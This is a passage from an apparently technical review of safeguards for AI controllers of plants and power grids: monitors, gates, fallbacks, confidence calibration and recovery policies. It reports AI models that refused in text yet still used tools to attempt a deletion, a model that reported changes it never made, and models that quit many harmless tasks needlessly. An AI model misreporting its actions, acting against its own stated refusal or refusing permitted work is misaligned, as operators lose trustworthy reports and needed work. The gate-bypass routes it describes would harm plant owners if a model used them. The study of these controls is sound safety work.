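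Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use some of the untrusted software's output, which safety standards normally forbid. In one test, an obstacle stood in the neighbouring lane. A monitor without lane information braked for it, and the car finished one run in 10. When the monitor received the lane positions from the driving software, the car finished seven in 10, again without a collision.

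The original guarantee provably survives if the information the monitor borrows is independent of the function it is checking. A monitor checking obstacle detection can therefore borrow from lane detection, which does not feed into obstacle detection, but it cannot borrow data that the obstacle detector relies on, since one error could mislead both the detector and the monitor. By the same reasoning, a gate that checks line flows on a power grid should not take its load figures from the model whose plan it is checking. Even permitted borrowing carries some risk, because the new design can be more dangerous than the old one if lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

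Designers can also train the untrusted controller to avoid commands that the monitor would reject. Damare and colleagues heavily penalized their neural network during training for every command that would have triggered a switch to the fallback controller. This reduces interruptions, but it teaches the network nothing about hazards that the monitor cannot detect.

### When no usable answer arrives

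A gate that runs only when a command arrives is useless if the model stops responding. The tank's monitor has to read the level every minute whether or not the model has answered. If it ran only when it received a command, and commands could be 4 minutes apart, the switching level would have to drop to 9.1 m, and no level would be low enough if the connection were lost completely.

The simplest protection is a time limit. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built one into a system for neural-network controllers. Software and graphics processors for neural networks are fast on average but sometimes much slower, so a correct answer can arrive too late. When the network misses its deadline, the monitor can switch to the safe controller's output.

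Nesti and colleagues also keep the two controllers apart. The neural network runs in one virtual machine, while another on the same chip runs the monitor and safe controller and handles the sensors and actuators, so an attacker who breaks into the neural network's virtual machine should not be able to reach the motors. They tested the design on a rotating pendulum and a small wheeled rover, and the safe controller prevented failures caused by the neural network.

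A heartbeat is a short signal that a program sends at fixed intervals, such as every 10 seconds. If several in a row fail to arrive, the local controller treats the model as lost and stops waiting for it. When the model has nothing to do for an hour, the connection may fail long before anyone needs an answer, and missed heartbeats reveal this sooner than a time limit would. The heartbeat has to come from the process that does the work, because a separate program could keep sending it while the model hangs. Even a genuine heartbeat is no evidence that the model's answers make sense.

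Commands should also expire. Otherwise a pump that the model has set to full speed could stay there indefinitely after the connection fails. If commands expired after, say, 20 minutes, the pump would return to its standard setpoint unless the model renewed the command. Engineers would then know what the plant will do if the model stops sending commands, although they still have to choose a safe standard setpoint. The gate should also reject commands based on readings older than a set limit.

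The model may also reply in a form that the software cannot use. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, November 2026) addresses this in a system for restoring power after an outage. Several agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plan which customers to reconnect, which lines to repair, which switches to close and which local generators to start. Software gives the agents a list of the actions currently possible, and they must reply in a fixed format.

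If a call fails, returns nothing, breaks the format or names an action that is not on the list, fixed rules take over. They build plans from the same list and, where the choice between plans has failed, pick the plan with the highest score:

score = λ₁ × restored load + λ₂ × critical loads restored − λ₃ × voltage violations − λ₄ × line overloads

High-priority customers count more heavily toward restored load, and the operator can adjust the weights λ₁ to λ₄. After each action, a power-flow calculation gives the voltages and line loadings across the network. If any is outside its limits, the software cancels the action and resets the simulated network to its earlier state.

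In tests on the largest network, with 118 buses (the connection points of a grid), every reply from GPT-5.4 had a valid format, so the fallback for malformed answers never ran and the quality of its plans is unknown. One comparison method, a conventional search that tried out sequences of actions in simulation, gives a rough idea of how much performance might drop without the language model. On this network, the search restored about 3.5% less priority-weighted load than the language-model system when both could take 15 actions, and about 24% less when they could take 10.

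### TwinGridShield

A gate for a power grid has to predict the effect of a command on the whole network, because opening one line pushes its power onto others. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, does this with a network twin, a computer model of the present grid. The design dates from August 2026. The language model can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, cut some customers' load or do nothing, and it has no direct access to the equipment. The gate releases an action only if *G* = 1 in this rule:

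G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here *x* is the current state of the grid, *a* is the proposed action and f̂ is the twin's prediction of the resulting state. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. *S* is the set of acceptable states, in which the network is still connected, every line is within its rating, the generators are within their ranges, and load cuts stay within both a total budget and a separate budget for critical customers.

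If *G* = 0, the result is a no-op. The gate lists the limits the action would have broken and escalates the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. Until the operator or controller responds, this design is only as safe as doing nothing, whereas Simplex has a proven controller ready to take over immediately.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a standard network with 14 buses and 20 lines. A random source stood in for a language model under attack and proposed an unsafe action in 421 of 500 trials. A check of the command format released all 421, and a filter for suspicious phrases released 210. TwinGridShield released none and rejected no safe actions. Half of its decisions took less than 0.18 milliseconds, although the calculation would take longer on a large grid.

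The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Rafy used the same network model to run the gate and to decide which actions were unsafe. As Rafy acknowledges, it shows that the software follows its own rule. The more informative experiment gave the gate wrong information about the grid and measured its unsafe approval rate:

| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong by up to this much | Real line ratings this far below the model's |
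|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Overstated ratings do more damage than load errors because they all err in the same direction, while load errors can be positive or negative and partly cancel out. If the twin rates a line at 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80, the gate will approve a plan that puts 90 megawatts on it.

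The gate rejected no safe actions in this experiment either. It could not have done so with overstated ratings, because any action that breaks the limits in the model also breaks the lower limits of the real lines. The result therefore does not show that the gate avoids false rejections in general. To guard against a 20% rating error, engineers could make the gate treat every line as 20% weaker than the twin does. They would then lose that capacity on every line whose rating was correct, just as the cautious assumptions lowered the usable level of the tank.

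### A grid controller with ordinary generation control behind it

*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, July 2026) combines a gate with a working fallback controller. The untrusted part of the design is a decision transformer, which has the same kind of neural network as a language model but learned from control records instead of text. It adjusts 48 generators so that supply keeps up with demand. Automatic generation control, a simple and long-established method, normally does this job. Shamseldein trained the transformer on 12 hours of simulated operation and tested it on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America.

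Each proposal has to pass two checks. The line-flow check estimates the new flows from the measured ones:

P_new ≈ P_measured + H × ΔP

ΔP is the proposed change in each generator's output, and the matrix *H* gives the effect of each change on each line. The line check rejects the proposal if any line would exceed its emergency rating. The frequency check then simulates the next second, treating the whole grid as one large rotating machine. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall to 59.4 hertz, the level at which customers automatically lose power, or would change by more than 0.5 hertz per second. If either check rejects the proposal, automatic generation control sets the generators' output for that step. The neural network and the two checks take about 10 milliseconds in total.

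The first version of the controller proposed absolute power levels, and the gate rejected all of them. Shamseldein then made it propose small adjustments instead. On the grid the controller had trained for, in which wind turbines had replaced 14 of the largest generators, automatic generation control then had to take over in only 0.78% of steps. With the original generators, whose heavy rotors make the frequency change more slowly, automatic generation control had to take over in 99.9% of steps.

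A fallback controller should take over when the model can't handle the situation, so in one sense this is a success. But at a 99.9% rejection rate, the grid is running on ordinary generation control, and its owner gets no benefit from the new controller. An operator who watches only the frequency might not notice. The operator's screen should therefore show the rejection rate, because a sudden rise would be an early sign that the plant has moved away from the conditions the model was built for.

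The simulator limits what we can conclude from these results. It forced generation and demand to balance at every step, which kept the frequency close to 60 hertz under every controller. The new controller reduced the accumulated control error by more than 99%, but the error under ordinary generation control was already close to zero. The forced balance also made it easier for the gate to keep the frequency within its limits. Shamseldein also tried to simulate the loss of each of 20 important lines, but the power-flow calculation found no solution in 19 cases, so the design remains largely untested against one of the most common emergencies on a grid.

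The frequency check also can't detect generators in one region swinging against those in another, because its model treats the grid as a single machine. Shamseldein names this as the main gap to close.

### Grid-Agent

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to plan how to clear voltage problems, overloads and disconnections in a power network by switching lines, using batteries and cutting load. The model writes a plan of several actions, and other software carries it out in a sandbox, a separate copy of the network. A validator then recalculates the power flow to check whether the problems are gone and whether new ones have appeared. If the plan has not improved the network's condition, the software returns the copy to its earlier state and the model plans again.

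Grid-Agent rolls back failed plans only in a copy of the grid, and those plans never reach the real one. But if a plan works in the copy and then goes badly in the field, Grid-Agent can't undo its actions on real equipment.

Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on three small test networks. Four solved every scenario, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite solved 63% and GPT-4.1 nano 44%. Both were small models in 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. But their failures illustrate a general limit of gates. Although the sandbox kept the bad plans away from the grid, the original overloads remained. Zhang and colleagues do not describe a fallback controller to deal with them.

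Grid-Agent and TwinGridShield also differ in how they handle a grid that already exceeds its limits. Suppose a storm leaves three lines overloaded and each available action relieves one of them. TwinGridShield would refuse all three actions, because each would leave two lines over their limits. Grid-Agent can combine the actions into one plan, keeping partial improvements in the copy while it looks for the rest. This is more useful in an emergency, but the operator gets a weaker assurance, because the improved grid may still have overloads if Grid-Agent runs out of attempts.

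### What the guarantee assumes

Rafy proves that no released command takes the modelled grid outside its limits, and Damare and colleagues prove that a plant that starts in its recoverable region stays safe. Neither proof depends on how good the untrusted controller is, so an update from the supplier doesn't invalidate them. This is an advantage over methods that rely on testing the model. But the proofs depend on four conditions at the plant.

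Every command has to go through the gate. Plants often have several routes to the same equipment, such as an operator's web page, a supplier's remote connection or an old maintenance script. If the model can use any of them, or can edit the gate's limits, the guarantee no longer applies. Separate credentials and isolated machines make this condition easier to check than the others.

The gate's digital twin of the plant also has to be correct, because a proof about the twin applies to the real grid only as far as the two agree. Rafy's experiment covers wrong loads and ratings, but the twin could also have an outdated record of which switches are open, or receive false measurements from an attacker.

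The list of limits has to be complete. TwinGridShield uses a simplified power-flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so it could approve an action that causes a voltage collapse. It also checks one action at a time, without checking whether the grid could still be returned to a safe state afterward. As with the tank, a series of individually acceptable actions could lead to a state from which no available action prevents harm. Simplex avoids this by requiring the plant to stay recoverable after every step, but someone first has to work out which states are recoverable. Damare and colleagues did this for one voltage limit on a microgrid, and needed a separate certificate for each of three equipment combinations. Nobody has done it for a regional grid controlled by a language model.

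Finally, the fallback has to work when the gate switches to it. It should not depend on the network connection or the sensor whose failure stopped the model. It also has to suit the current state of the plant, which may have changed since engineers designed the fallback. In TwinGridShield, the fallback may be a human operator, whose time and attention are limited. Engineers can look for hidden faults in a rarely used fallback by deliberately making the model fail, for example by disconnecting it, delaying its answers or sending the gate malformed commands. They can do this first in a simulator and then on the plant when a mistake would do little harm.

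## The case for teaching the model to hold back when unsure

A gate can enforce only the limits that engineers have written into it. Suppose a work order tells the model to stop "the north pump" for maintenance, and the site has two pumps on its north side. Stopping either one keeps every pressure and flow within its limits, so the gate would approve either command, even though stopping the wrong one would leave a technician opening a running pump. Unlike the gate, the language model reads the work order, along with the operators' notes and the maintenance history, so it might notice that the order fits two pumps or that the current readings don't match anything in the manual.

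This difference is the reason to teach the model restraint. A model that stops or asks when it is unsure could catch mistakes that no list of limits covers. But it must first express its doubt in a form that software can act on.

### Measuring doubt

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is, which adds about one line to each answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that models tend to reply with high, round numbers, and that training them to please human raters may make this worse.

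Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 questions by looking up articles step by step. At each step, it estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 72% of the questions correctly but overestimated its chances at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in a run and 61 points late, although the late figure comes from only 13 readings. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, underestimated its chances by 17 points at the first step and overestimated them by 32 points at the sixth. Correcting its average bias left the late errors almost unchanged. In a plant, overconfidence is worse late in a task because some equipment has already moved by then.

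Gemini's successful runs still tended to have higher stated probabilities than its failed ones. An engineer can therefore use stated confidence to rank decisions by how doubtful they are, but can't take "90%" to mean a 90% chance.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and treat the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and the software must recognise when two differently worded commands mean the same thing. The model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tried 20 versions of the prompt for each decision, and in some scenarios the model never chose the correct option.

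### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a model's rough confidence scores into a rule for when a person should decide. The model scores each option on a list. Engineers collect past cases with known right answers, check how low the model sometimes scored those answers, and use this to set a threshold. In a new case, the software keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. The system acts if one option remains and refers the choice to a person if more than one does.

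Let *N* be the number of past cases and ε the share of misses that the engineers will tolerate. If the model gave the right option in case *i* a score of sᵢ, the error for that case is κᵢ = 1 − sᵢ. The engineers sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that error q. The software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q. If new cases come from the same source as the old ones, the right option will be among those kept with probability at least 1 − ε.

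Suppose a grid operator has 19 past cases and tolerates a 10% miss rate. Then k = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest error belongs to the case with the second-lowest score. If the lowest scores for the right option were 0.08, 0.22 and 0.35, the threshold is 0.22. Two new overloads then come in:

| Option | Score on Monday | Score on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Lower generator 1 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Open line 7 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
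| Cut some load | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Change nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On Monday only the first option reaches 0.22, so the system lowers the generator. On Tuesday two options remain, and the system asks the operator to choose.

With a tolerance of 5%, k rises to 19 and the threshold drops to 0.08. Three options now remain on Monday, so the system asks on both days. With a tolerance of 1%, k would be 20, but there are only 19 cases, so the system would have to keep every option and ask every time until the operator had collected at least 99. A tolerance of 1 in 1,000 would require 999.

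The guarantee is an average over all decisions, including those the system refers to a person. Suppose the system asks a person in 90% of cases and misses the right option in 5% of all cases. If all the misses fall among the 10% of cases where it acts alone, half of those actions are wrong. An owner should therefore measure the error rate of the actions the system takes alone separately.

Sequences of actions need more care because the risks add up. Ten steps with a 5% risk each could carry a total risk of up to 50%. Ren and colleagues solve this by calibrating on whole sequences. Each past sequence counts as one case, and its score is the lowest score the model gave the right action at any step. The resulting threshold applies to the whole task.

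### Robots that ask for help

Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind built this method into KnowNo, probably the best-known early example of a language model that follows a rule for when to ask for help. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal, so the robot should ask which one.

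In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. With a target of 75%, the arm completed 74% of its tasks over 50 trials, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. But it asked at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. When the researchers switched to a weaker model for a set of kitchen tasks, the plans still met their target, but the share of cases that needed help rose from 67% to 86%. This is useful in a safeguard, because the weaker model led to more questions instead of more mistakes. Labelling the 400 calibration examples took a few hours. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers correctly.

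Control-room operators could not answer questions at more than half of all steps, and later work has tried to reduce how often models ask. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small model, Gemma3-1B, to need less help moving objects around a simulated grid. Their training applies a penalty when a wrong action scores above the threshold along with the right one. If the right action scores below the threshold, the penalty does not apply, and ordinary training first raises that action's score. At a 95% target, the model asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training alone.

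The number of questions depended heavily on the target:

| Target for including the right action throughout a mission | Steps at which the model asked | Missions completed without any help |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

An unsure model can sometimes resolve its doubt without asking a person. *CovNav* (2026) uses conformal prediction to switch a navigating robot between quick answers and slower deliberation. A model running a plant could similarly take another sensor reading or rerun a calculation before calling the operator, if the process is slow enough to allow the delay.

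Training can also teach a model when to stop. Lin and colleagues describe a method that sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then trains it to add "sure" or "unsure" accordingly. Another method, for agents that take many steps, rewards stopping in runs that would have failed and penalises it in runs that would have succeeded. This is closer to what a plant needs because it discourages needless stops. However, the model may learn to produce the rewarded signal while still making the same errors.

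### The quitting study

KnowNo needs a list of options and a set of labelled cases. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried a much simpler method in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, telling the model that it could stop. They ran 12 models through 144 scenarios with emulated tools, such as bank accounts, door locks and traffic controls. The user's instructions were harmless but left out something important.

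Each model worked under three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting. The second allowed the model to quit at any time. The third said it *must* quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could safely find out more. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, generated the tools' responses and scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

On average, the third prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Permission to quit alone raised safety by only 0.17. In one scenario, a user asked the model to transfer all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two. With permission to quit, the model wrote that the note was ambiguous and sent the Bitcoin to the first address anyway. With the third prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

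The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the results for the third prompt compared with the baseline:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.77 |
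| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

All of these models are well behind current ones, and newer open models may follow such an instruction more reliably than the Llama models did.

Oddly, a model can abandon 72% of its tasks and remain about as helpful as before. Averaging partly explains this. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 points of helpfulness on average, while the six open models, most of which rarely quit, gained about 0.04. GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its score.

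Claude 4 Sonnet's score needs a different explanation. It continued with only 28% of its tasks. Even a perfect 3 on each of those would give an average of 0.83 across all tasks, but its score was 1.03, so the judge must have given some credit for tasks that the model quit. The scoring rules allow this because they reward an agent for explaining clearly why it can't finish and for asking a useful question. Quitting also sacrificed little, since a baseline score of about 1 means there was only a small chance that the model had done what the user wanted.

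Another limitation is that every scenario in the study contained a trap, while most instructions at a working plant are routine. Without routine tasks, the study can't measure how often the model would quit needlessly. A plant owner would most want to know this false rejection rate before adding such a prompt.

The safety score counts only the risks of the actions an agent takes, so an agent that does nothing gets the full score of 3. The emulated tools include an emergency dispatch system, where doing nothing could lead to a death. On a power grid, a model that quit while a line overheated would also score 3. Some of the gain in safety therefore comes from the scoring rule. A language model also made up the tools' responses, so the test didn't simulate the physics of real equipment, such as a pump that keeps running after the agent quits.

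The study is good evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can make some models stop before a risky action. Adding them takes almost no effort, but we can't tell from the results how much useful work a plant would lose.

A model can also refuse in words and still act. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, asked seven older models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in their text, but four of those six used the tools anyway, and some attempted the deletion. The model at the Korean plant did the opposite when it reported changes it had never made. The test was tiny, with one run per model on this task, but it suggests a simple precaution. Once a model has written that it will hold back, external software should block its commands until a person lifts the block. When Yu and colleagues replayed their recorded failures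 through such a check, it flagged every unsafe command before the first change.

### Looking before acting

An unsure model can hold back without giving up by acting only on what it has observed and looking further before it commits itself. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared this conservative approach with an aggressive one, in which the model guesses missing facts and plans all the way to the goal.

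The researchers used two text-based worlds. In one, the model had to find a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing which rooms were connected. In the other, it had to carry a household object from one room to another without knowing where things were. The conservative agent planned as far as the next unexplored room, looked around and planned again. The aggressive agent assumed a layout and changed its plan only when an action failed. For each approach, they tested models that wrote the plan themselves and models that wrote a formal description of the world, which a conventional planning program used to produce the plan.

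Conservative and aggressive agents solved a similar share of problems across three models, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, but the conservative agents usually had far fewer failed attempts. The one exception was in the household world, where conservative agents that wrote formal descriptions failed more often than the aggressive ones. In the coin world, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the model if they received statistics about typical layouts. Without the statistics, they saved few calls and still failed more often.

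In this experiment, caution made the agent slower and more expensive to run but barely less accurate, which is a better trade-off than quitting. Huang and colleagues recommend caution where failures are costly or irreversible, as in automating a laboratory procedure. They also tried a compromise in which the agent starts aggressively and becomes conservative after a set number of failures. For agents that wrote their own plans, this reduced failures while using almost as few calls as the aggressive approach.

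Mistakes could do more harm on a power grid than in these simulated worlds. In the simulators, the software rejected failed actions and nothing changed. If a model wrongly assumes that a switch is open, the grid may carry out its next command and overload a line. The compromise relies on a few failures to trigger caution, so it is a poor choice for a grid. The models also treated likely facts almost as if they were certain. If the statistics put one room west of another 83% of the time, the agents tended to plan as if it were always there. The statistics in the experiment were accurate, but a plant's old drawings may be wrong.

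### When conditions are new

Critics of this approach argue that a model's confidence is least reliable when it matters most. A utility might calibrate its model on two years of ordinary days and then depend on it in an ice storm. The conformal guarantee wouldn't cover the storm, because conditions would no longer resemble the calibration cases. Before training, the small model Wang and colleagues used was confident in a wrong action on every test question. Calibration made it request help at every step, but only because the calibration cases had exposed the problem.

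Wang and colleagues also tested their trained model in surroundings it had not seen. With help, it completed 98% of missions correctly, above the 95% target. This is encouraging, but the new missions were of the same four types, with different objects on a smaller grid, which is a much milder change than a storm.

Lin and colleagues point out that bad data can also make a model confidently wrong, because an error in what it perceives enters before any reasoning starts and becomes a premise the model never questions. If a temperature sensor sticks at 60 °C, the model may reason correctly from that reading even after the real temperature has changed.

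The best reply is to let the model's doubt block an action that the gate would approve, but never let its confidence release one that the gate would reject. If the model is wrongly confident during an ice storm, the gate then protects the plant as well as it did before. This holds only if the owner doesn't loosen the gate on the grounds that the model is careful.

Ordinary software can also check whether conditions are new. It can compare the load, the temperature and the number of lines out of service with their ranges in the calibration cases, and send every decision to a person when any of them is out of range. Engineers can add simulated storms to the calibration cases. Both measures help, but the software will detect only the kinds of novelty that somebody thought to list. Gates have the same weakness, and the model was meant to make up for it.

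### Stopping halfway

Another objection is that stopping can itself do harm. Suppose the model is moving a neighbourhood from power line A to power line B. It first closes a switch that joins the two lines, then opens the switch to A. If it stops after the first step, the lines stay joined, and a short circuit could draw more current than the breakers can interrupt. Reversing the steps avoids this, but stopping between them then leaves the neighbourhood without power.

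A threshold on confidence takes no account of this, because the same doubt can call for opposite decisions at different moments. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing what happens after each choice:

A = E[U | stop, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *U* is the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The system should stop only if *A* is positive.

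If the switching has a 10% chance of going wrong and a failure means a loss of 100 units, continuing has an expected loss of 10. Before the first step, stopping causes only a delay, a loss of 2. Then *A* = −2 − (−10) = 8, and the model should stop. After the first step, stopping leaves the lines joined, which might mean a loss of 30. If the risk of continuing is still 10%, *A* = −30 − (−10) = −20, and the model should finish the job, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

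The numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate. Lin and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard yet for estimating *A*, and that the usual tests of when a model should decline to answer don't account for the harm from leaving work partly finished. The quitting study has the same limitation.

The obvious remedy is to settle doubts before the first step, when stopping is least disruptive. The model should lay out the whole sequence, and the check should cover all of it. Multiplying the confidence in each step is a poor way to check a sequence because it assumes the steps are independent. Under that assumption, ten steps at 99% each have about a 90% chance of overall success. But if all ten rely on the same network diagram, an error in the diagram may ruin every step at once, and a correct diagram makes them all more likely to succeed. Calibrating on whole sequences, as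 Ren and colleagues did, avoids the multiplication.

Some doubts can arise only midway through a sequence of steps, for example when a switch doesn't respond. Engineers can prepare for these by marking hold points, the stages at which the equipment can safely wait. If the model becomes unsure between two hold points, conventional automation would either finish the steps to the next one or reverse them to the last one, following instructions that engineers wrote in advance. Where two steps must never be separated, the model should have a single command for both, so that it can't stop between them.

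## The case for recovery instead of refusal

Hold points help when the model is uncertain about a job it started. Often, though, the plant is already becoming unsafe before the model acts. For example, when a reactor is heating up because its cooling is failing, the temperature keeps rising if the gate rejects the model's plan or the model refuses to propose one. Refusal is therefore an action with consequences. It may still be the best option, but something has to compare it with the alternatives. On this view, a safeguard should choose the next safe action as well as block the bad one.

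Simplex does this wherever engineers have a proven controller to switch to. Many systems that a language model might run have no such controller, so *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to create the fallback.

### A guardrail that learns to recover

Their design, ReGuard, starts from the state *x*, which is everything that matters about the system at one moment, such as a car's position and heading. The failure set contains the states that must never occur, such as a collision. A margin function ℓ(x) gives the distance to the nearest failure and turns negative inside the failure set. The safety value function then looks ahead:

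V(x) = max over all policies of [ min over all future times t of ℓ(xₜ) ]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each policy, the inner part of the formula gives the closest the system ever comes to failure. V is that distance under the best possible policy, so if V is negative, no policy can prevent the failure any more.

In the water tank from the Simplex example, a level of 9.8 m leaves a margin of 0.2 m. With the inlet fully open, the water rises another 0.5 m while the valve closes, so V is −0.3 m and the tank will overflow. The states where V is zero or more form the recoverable region for the best possible fallback.

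If the result of an action is certain, its score is the value of the state *x′* that it leads to:

Q(x, a) = V(x′)

The monitor lets the model's action through if its score is positive. Otherwise the fallback policy takes the action with the highest score.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for a system described in text, so ReGuard learns an approximation by trial and error in a simulator. After each step, training moves the score toward

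(1 − γ) ℓ(x′) + γ min{ ℓ(x′), max over a′ of Q(x′, a′) }

with γ set to 0.99. The second term carries bad news backward. If every action available at *x′* leads to a crash, the action that led to *x′* also gets a low score. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, in this way. The driving version took 66 hours on one graphics card.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

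In the driving test, a simulated car moved at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the guardrail read a text description of the scene and chose left, right or straight on. These are the results when each guardrail steered the whole way:

| Guardrail | Reached the end safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
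| Trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Comparing ReGuard with refusal is more useful than comparing it with these older models. Pandya and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next step would end in a crash. When it predicted one, it stopped the simulation. This gave the lowest failure rate, but the car reached the end no more often than it did without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest completion rate with each of the three language models it supervised, and it wasn't retrained for any of them.

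The low failure rate came from a stop that the car could not make, because it moved at constant speed and could not brake. The test therefore represents systems with no safe way to stop, and provides little evidence about systems that have one. ReGuard's training also rewarded reaching the end, which partly explains its completion rate.

Adding a recovery policy to the classifier barely helped. One such policy reached the end in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start, but the classifier triggered it only when the next step would cause a crash, which was often too late to turn. A good fallback needs a monitor that accounts for how much time the fallback requires.

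The shopping test shows the same problem. An agent had to bring a cart below $50 by removing at most five items. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. Llama-3.1-8B removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47, which lowered the total each time. But after the third removal it could no longer succeed, because it had only two removals left and the two cheapest remaining items cost $16.99 and $34.00, or $50.99 together. A check on the running total would not have flagged that step, whereas V fell from $18.54 to −$0.99. ReGuard finished the same cart at $40.94. It succeeded on seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, so the test is too small and too easy to separate them.

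In the last test, ReGuard advised a driver, played by another language model, only when the driver's intended move scored badly. It gave advice at 62% of steps, and the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver ignored any advice that did not sound urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. The experimenters gave ReGuard the correct move, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. A correct recovery plan may still fail if an operator has to accept it first.

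### Planning a recovery in a process plant

Language models can also write the recovery plan, with ordinary software deciding whether to use it. The group behind the tutorial on fault recovery tested this in June 2026 on two simulated plants. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, used a mixing unit with four tanks and a chemical reactor with a cooling jacket. After a fault, the system works as follows:

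1. Conventional monitoring software detects the fault and identifies it.
2. A language model reads the relevant part of a database of the plant's equipment, operating states and limits, and chooses a state to move to.
3. A second call to the model chooses which pumps and valves to switch on, or which setpoints to change.
4. A simulator runs the plan with the fault included.
5. Fixed rules check the result against the plant's limits, the time to recover and what the actuators can do. If the plan fails, the model receives the reason and tries again.

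In the reactor tests, the model could retry five times before a fixed fallback policy took over. A real plant would set this number from the time available. If the plant reaches a limit after time *T*, the fallback needs time *F* and each attempt takes time *t*, the number of attempts is

n = (T − F) / t, rounded down

If the limit is 4 minutes away, the fallback takes 90 seconds and each attempt takes 25 seconds, the model can try its plan once and retry five times before it must start the fallback.

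Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with two small OpenAI models:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: failed pump, clog or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: loss of heat transfer | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
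| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Runs averaged about 33 to 52 seconds, depending on the plant and model. In the reactor tests, a run that ended with the fallback counted as a failure even if the plant kept operating, so the table measures how often the language model found the recovery, not how often the plant was safe.

The loss of heat transfer shows why a no-op, which keeps the old setpoints, can be a poor response. The cooling valve opened fully, but the reactor's temperature still rose past its normal safety threshold and would have stayed too high under the old setpoints. The successful plans reduced the flow of chemicals into the reactor, so it produced less heat and less product.

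Retries helped only with some errors. With the stuck valve, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries on average and always succeeded. GPT-4o-mini never recovered after its first plan failed. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues suggest that the system should give up when the same kind of error keeps recurring, instead of after a fixed number of attempts. They also recommend telling the model which limit it broke, by how much and on which actuator. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a building controller tested in simulation, allows no retries and switches to a rule-based fallback after one invalid answer or failed call. That seems too strict for a system that acts every 15 minutes, since there is time for several attempts.

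A more serious limitation is that the simulator can check a plan only against faults that somebody has modelled. A main reason for using a language model is to handle unforeseen faults, and the simulator is of little use for checking plans for those.

### A ladder of reduced operation

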